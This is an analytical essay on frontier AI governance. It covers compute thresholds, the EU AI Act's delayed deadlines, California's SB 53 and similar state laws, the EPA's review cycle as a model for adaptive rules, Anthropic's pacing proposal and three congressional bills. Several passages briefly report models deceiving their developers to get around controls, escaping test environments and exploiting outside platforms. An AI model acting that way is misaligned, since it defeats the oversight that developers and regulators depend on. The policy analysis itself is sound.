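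The threshold uses compute as a stand-in for ability, but the compute needed for a given ability keeps falling. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that efficiency often doubles every 16 months, so a fixed threshold will miss new models that are as powerful as the older, less efficient ones it still covers. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁶ operations today could be matched with 10²⁵ in almost four and a half years. The 16-month figure matches a 2020 OpenAI estimate for image recognition, and language models have improved faster. If efficiency tripled every year, the tenfold saving would take just over two years.

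Counting training operations also leaves out what happens after training. A model can do better on hard problems if its operator uses more computation on each answer, and a developer can train a small model on the output of a large one, which transfers some of the ability with relatively little computation.

AI companies have started to discuss other measures. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Each developer would promise not to pass a limit until its ability to understand and monitor its models had reached a given milestone. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but cautioned that loss has drawbacks as a basis for limits.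 Pretraining loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems, so two models with the same loss could differ greatly in what they can do.

No single threshold is likely to stay reliable for long. The EU's approach partly allows for this, because the Commission can designate a model that is below the threshold but as capable as those above it. California has no equivalent power for individual models, so its coverage depends more on the threshold being right.

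### Six days before the deadline

The EU has already revised another part of the Act, the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI such as screening job applicants, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026. Companies were supposed to show compliance mainly by following harmonised technical standards, but key standards weren't ready, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. The Commission proposed a delay on 19 November 2025, and legislators adopted the final text on 29 June 2026. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) records that the text took effect on 27 July, six days before the old deadline.

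| Duty | New start date |
|---|---|
| Marking AI-generated content in machine-readable form | 2 December 2026 |
| Rules for stand-alone high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 |
| Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products, such as machinery | 2 August 2028 |

Loyens & Loeff's *Extended deadlines for high-risk AI systems* gives these dates and the official reason, which is to have standards and support in place before enforcement begins. The amendment did not postpone the main duties on general-purpose models. ComplexDiscovery noted in June that the AI Office's full enforcement role was still due to begin on 2 August 2026.

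The Commission had first suggested something closer to an if-then commitment, in which the high-risk duties would begin a set time after it confirmed that the standards were ready, and no later than the new dates. Legislators kept only the dates. The condition would have started the duties sooner if work on the standards went well, but it would also have given the people writing them, many of whom work for companies, some control over when the duties began. Fixed dates let companies plan, though companies may also suspect that a law postponed once will be postponed again. This is a form of the time-inconsistency problem, since companies that expect another delay will put less work into complying.

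So the EU can revise its law in a little over seven months when the Commission, Parliament and most governments want the same change. But this change relieved companies of work, and may have been easier to agree on than one that added work.

### Promises that companies write and states enforce

California took a different approach with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026. Its strictest duties apply to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations and had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. These developers must publish a frontier safety framework and follow it. The law lists the subjects the framework must cover, including capability thresholds, protection of model weights and the criteria for updating the framework, but each company decides what to promise on each subject.

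According to the California Assembly's analysis, the bill prescribes no particular standards. It only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

A promise therefore has legal force for as long as the company keeps it in the document. Breaking it can bring a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. That penalty is small by the standards of the theory of escape clauses. A model that earns $10 million a day makes $1 million in under two and a half hours, so the fine alone would not stop a company that had much to gain from an early release. Bad publicity and the prospect of harsher laws may be stronger deterrents.

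A company can also avoid the penalty by changing what its framework promises. If the change is material, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Anthropic's own rule requires publication sooner, by the day a change takes effect. The law sets no standard for the justification and does not require the company to analyse the added risk beforehand. But it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that gives a false reason for loosening its framework may therefore be breaking the law, whereas before 2026 it would mainly have risked embarrassment.

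The framework a developer uses to meet its legal duties may not be the one that gets public attention. Williams and Freund mention in a footnote that Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for its statutory obligations. A company that faces fines for missing a goal will understandably want to keep ambitious goals out of the document the state enforces. But the duties to comply and to justify changes then probably apply most clearly to the more cautious document. If other developers do the same, the law will enforce only their minimum commitments, and their stronger promises will remain as easy to change as before.

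New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow much the same design, and both take effect at the start of 2027. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the free-market American Enterprise Institute, describes all three laws as built on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right place to start with a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. New York allows 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury.

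### What incident reports and audits add

Incident reports give the state evidence it could not otherwise collect, but only about events that meet the legal definition. California's definition covers actual catastrophic harm, as well as theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury. It also covers cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

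OpenAI's Hugging Face accident may well fall outside that definition, because nobody was hurt and it is arguable whether the models deceived OpenAI in the relevant sense. Yet it was serious enough for the company to pause some of its training. The definition was written in 2025 around injury and deception, so it fits poorly with an incident that mattered mainly as a warning.

Audits can reveal failures that companies haven't noticed. Illinois is the first state to require annual audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor who compared Anthropic's framework with the settings on its systems might have found the gap in its biological safeguards well before eleven months had passed. Auditing a company against its own framework is less useful if the framework is weak, because a company that promises little can pass every year.

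California recently enacted two laws to start building the supply of auditors. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems for safety, and AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The laws address Anthropic's objection that no established organisations exist to review its reports.

### A law meant to produce evidence

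*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, says policymakers face an "evidence dilemma". Acting too soon may entrench rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report presents SB 53 as a way to ease this dilemma, because it requires companies to disclose evidence that lawmakers can use in later laws. Several of the report's writers and advisers have since moved to organisations with a stake in the law, including Anthropic, OpenAI and the California office that receives the incident reports.

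The *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* also requires California's Department of Technology to review the evidence by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, and recommend whether to change the Act's definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer. The definitions should reflect technological developments, scientific literature and widely accepted national and international standards. Anthropic's figures on training compute would be an obvious item for the first review.

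The recommendations go to the Legislature, which can ignore them. Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) notes no guarantee that the thresholds will keep pace with training techniques. The arrangement has the same weakness as the delta smelt plan that Wanger rejected. It is also slow, because an ordinary California law passed in 2027 takes effect in January 2028, so a flaw the department reports at the first opportunity could remain for another year.

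Political events may overtake this schedule. In November 2026, less than a year after SB 53 took effect, Governor Gavin Newsom's administration published recommendations for a much stricter system. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a system in which the state itself would set baseline standards and companies would have to undergo independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency and cap the use of AI to design its successors. The proposal would also widen incident reporting.

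The administration cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. The "trust but verify" approach is supposed to work roughly this way, with evidence leading to stronger rules. But many of these incidents became public through company announcements and the press, so they are weak evidence that SB 53's reporting system produced the change. Newsom leaves office in January 2027, and a new governor and Legislature will decide what to do with the recommendations.

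### How rarely regulators plan to revise

California's combination of scheduled reviews and required evidence is unusual. In a survey published in 2010, Lawrence McCray, Kenneth Oye and Arthur Petersen looked for it in American environmental, health and safety regulation and found only a handful of cases. They called the practice planned adaptation, and they counted a programme only if it both revised its rules in the light of new knowledge and took steps to produce that knowledge. Their survey was a first attempt and not comprehensive, so it is better evidence that the practice is rare than of how rare it is.

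The federal limits on particles in the air are a leading example. The Clean Air Act fixes the goal of protecting public health with an adequate margin of safety. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) sets the numerical limits and must review each one every five years with advice from an independent scientific committee.

In 1997 the EPA set its first limits for fine particles, those smaller than 2.5 micrometres. Industry disputed the two large studies that linked such particles to early deaths. President Clinton directed the agency to complete another review before it enforced the new limits, and Congress paid for a major research programme. An independent institute, funded jointly by the EPA and carmakers, obtained the original data from both studies, reanalysed them and broadly confirmed the results in 2000. The agency later tightened the rules in several steps:

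| Year | Decision on fine particles |
|---|---|
| 1997 | Annual limit of 15 micrograms per cubic metre and daily limit of 65 |
| 2006 | Daily limit cut to 35 |
| 2012 | Annual limit cut to 12 |
| 2020 | No change |
| 2024 | Annual limit cut to 9 |

The process succeeded in an important respect, because the government acted on incomplete evidence, paid for better evidence and let that evidence affect the rule. Environmental groups and industry could both challenge the outcome in court, so the EPA had to explain its numbers.

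It was also slow. The review that Clinton wanted by 2002 ended in 2006, and two of the next three decisions came after gaps of six and eight years. Outside groups had to sue more than once to enforce the five-year schedule. The procedure also does not guarantee that rules become stricter or stay that way. In November 2025 the EPA, under a new administration, asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

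AI regulators could easily copy some of this, such as fixing a goal in law, scheduling reviews and creating an independent scientific committee. Matching the EPA's evidence would be nearly impossible. The EPA could compare pollution with death records in many cities, but a frontier AI regulator has no similar record of catastrophes and would have to rely on tests, near misses and information from the companies.

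Stanford FSI's *Big Frameworks Won't Fix AI's Global Governance Gaps* contrasts the long deadlock over general UN rules for cyberspace with the quicker work of a technical UN group, which began discussing vehicle cybersecurity in 2018 and approved a regulation in 2020. The regulation requires a carmaker to have a system for managing cybersecurity risks but leaves most of the technical choices to the company. An authority must approve the system, and its certificate expires after three years at most. A company that wants to keep selling therefore has to act, whereas under California's review clause nothing changes unless the Legislature acts. The essay argues that AI rules should likewise start from small revisions to existing regulations. That approach may suit AI in cars better than a general-purpose model that could help to make a weapon.

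### Amodei's waiting period

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Dario Amodei proposed federal legislation that would go well beyond disclosure. Frontier developers would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and admit evaluators into their companies. The government could block training it considered too risky. A developer whose new model was much stronger than its last would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using it to help build the next one.

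A law of this kind would hold Anthropic's American rivals to the same rule, which would address the collective-action problem Anthropic cited as its reason for dropping its promise to pause. Foreign developers would remain a separate problem.

The wait's usefulness would depend on what people could learn during it. METR published its review of the misalignment section of Anthropic's August risk report in October, so two or three months would allow a review of about that depth. That would not be enough time to create a difficult new test, because AISI needed five months to build Zero Energy. A fixed wait is easy to enforce, but it ends on schedule even if the evaluators have found something alarming. The government would then have to rely on its power to block training.

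Anthropic had earlier proposed a weaker bill. In October, Politico obtained a draft that the company had shared with a few congressional offices. TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026) reports that, under the draft, the government could block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage, or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. California uses almost the same figures to define the risks that companies must write about, so the draft would have turned a threshold for disclosure into a threshold for blocking models. After the leak, Anthropic's head of federal affairs said that the draft omitted some of what the company wanted, partly because its ideas about pacing were too new to have been written as legislation. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied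 that a company circulates a bill to show what it is asking for, and that these terms were bad.

### Three bills in Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three serious bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, establish a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

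| Bill | Who tests the models | How far the government's powers go |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Independent verification organisations | It could block dangerous models but would set no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | Developers would need its approval before releasing an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (a discussion draft) | Government evaluators working inside the companies | It would set safety standards, could block a release and could limit how fast capabilities grow |

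The SAFE draft leaves the most to the regulator. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that tests models, could require companies to specify limits on the growth of their models' capabilities, or on the resources used to build them, and to stay within those limits. It could also require a given level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. Congress would fix CAISI's powers and let it choose the numbers. This is the most adaptable of the three designs, but its effect depends heavily on who runs CAISI and whether they have the staff to challenge a developer. The draft also makes developers liable for unintended actions by their models against other people. Because courts consider harm after it occurs, liability can adapt without anyone rewriting a standard, but it is poor protection against a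 disaster too large for a company to pay for.

None of the three bills would override stronger state laws. By contrast, the original FRONTIER Act, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in July, was meant to set uniform national standards and avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

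Regulators might learn from comparing state laws, much as fishery managers learn from comparing different quotas in similar waters. The comparison would be limited, though, because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere. If the developer follows the strictest state's rules nationwide, nobody can observe what the looser rules would have done.

### Rules that favour the rich, and rules that come too late

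David Sacks, who advised the Trump administration on AI, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a company shapes the rules to suit itself. He objected in more detail to the compute threshold in Anthropic's draft bill, which applied to models above 10²⁵ operations. In 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he predicts that the bill would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". He adds that some of the ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

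The economics behind this objection are sound. If compliance costs $5 million a year, it takes 1 percent of revenue from a company with $500 million in sales, but 25 percent from one with $20 million. As computing gets cheaper, more small companies will cross any fixed computing threshold.

In EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks puts the proposed threshold about 100 times below the roughly 10²⁷ operations he associates with leading models. However, four days after that remark, Kaplan disclosed that most of Anthropic's recent models had used less than 10²⁶, so a threshold of 10²⁷ would have missed them. A threshold based on compute alone can't be both low enough to catch efficient models from rich companies and high enough to spare small companies. To address this, California adds a revenue test, which limits the burden on start-ups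 but could exempt a small company with a dangerous model.

It is harder to say whether Amodei's plan is self-serving. A waiting period would restrict whichever company had the strongest model, which is often Anthropic, and government evaluators would see things the company might prefer to hide. But a large company can also afford to comply with rules that would drain a smaller one's resources, and it benefits if customers regard regulated models as safer. Sacks also has his own interests as a venture capitalist.

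Some critics fear capture for the opposite reason, because they think companies already have too much control. In September 2026, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and many other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for standards set by government rather than AI companies, mandatory independent audits, and a federal law that left states free to go further. On this view, a law that enforces whatever framework a company chooses to write is a mild form of capture. In 2024, Reuel and Undheim had listed capture among the risks of adaptive governance, along with weak oversight and uncertainty for companies. A rule that officials often revise gives lobbyists many chances to influence it, and the companies have more staff to send to each meeting than anyone else.

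Binding rules could also arrive too late. Most of the SAFE draft would not take effect until 18 months after it became law. By comparison, AISI's two cyber tests were less than eight months apart, and OpenAI had to write its safeguards for Critical models in a few weeks. Regulators need time to hire staff and consult people before they set standards, and the EU's postponement shows the risk of starting duties before the standards exist. The draft would cover the gap by letting the Commerce Secretary issue emergency halting orders almost immediately after enactment. But companies would have little basis for predicting when the Secretary might use that power, because no standards would have been published yet.

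The executive branch is already moving faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's SI Force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors, more than a year before Illinois requires audits. They also describe the MONITOR Act's licensing system as effectively a formal version of the Trump administration's current approach. An administration can adopt or drop such a practice within weeks, whereas a licensing law would stay in force until Congress changed it.
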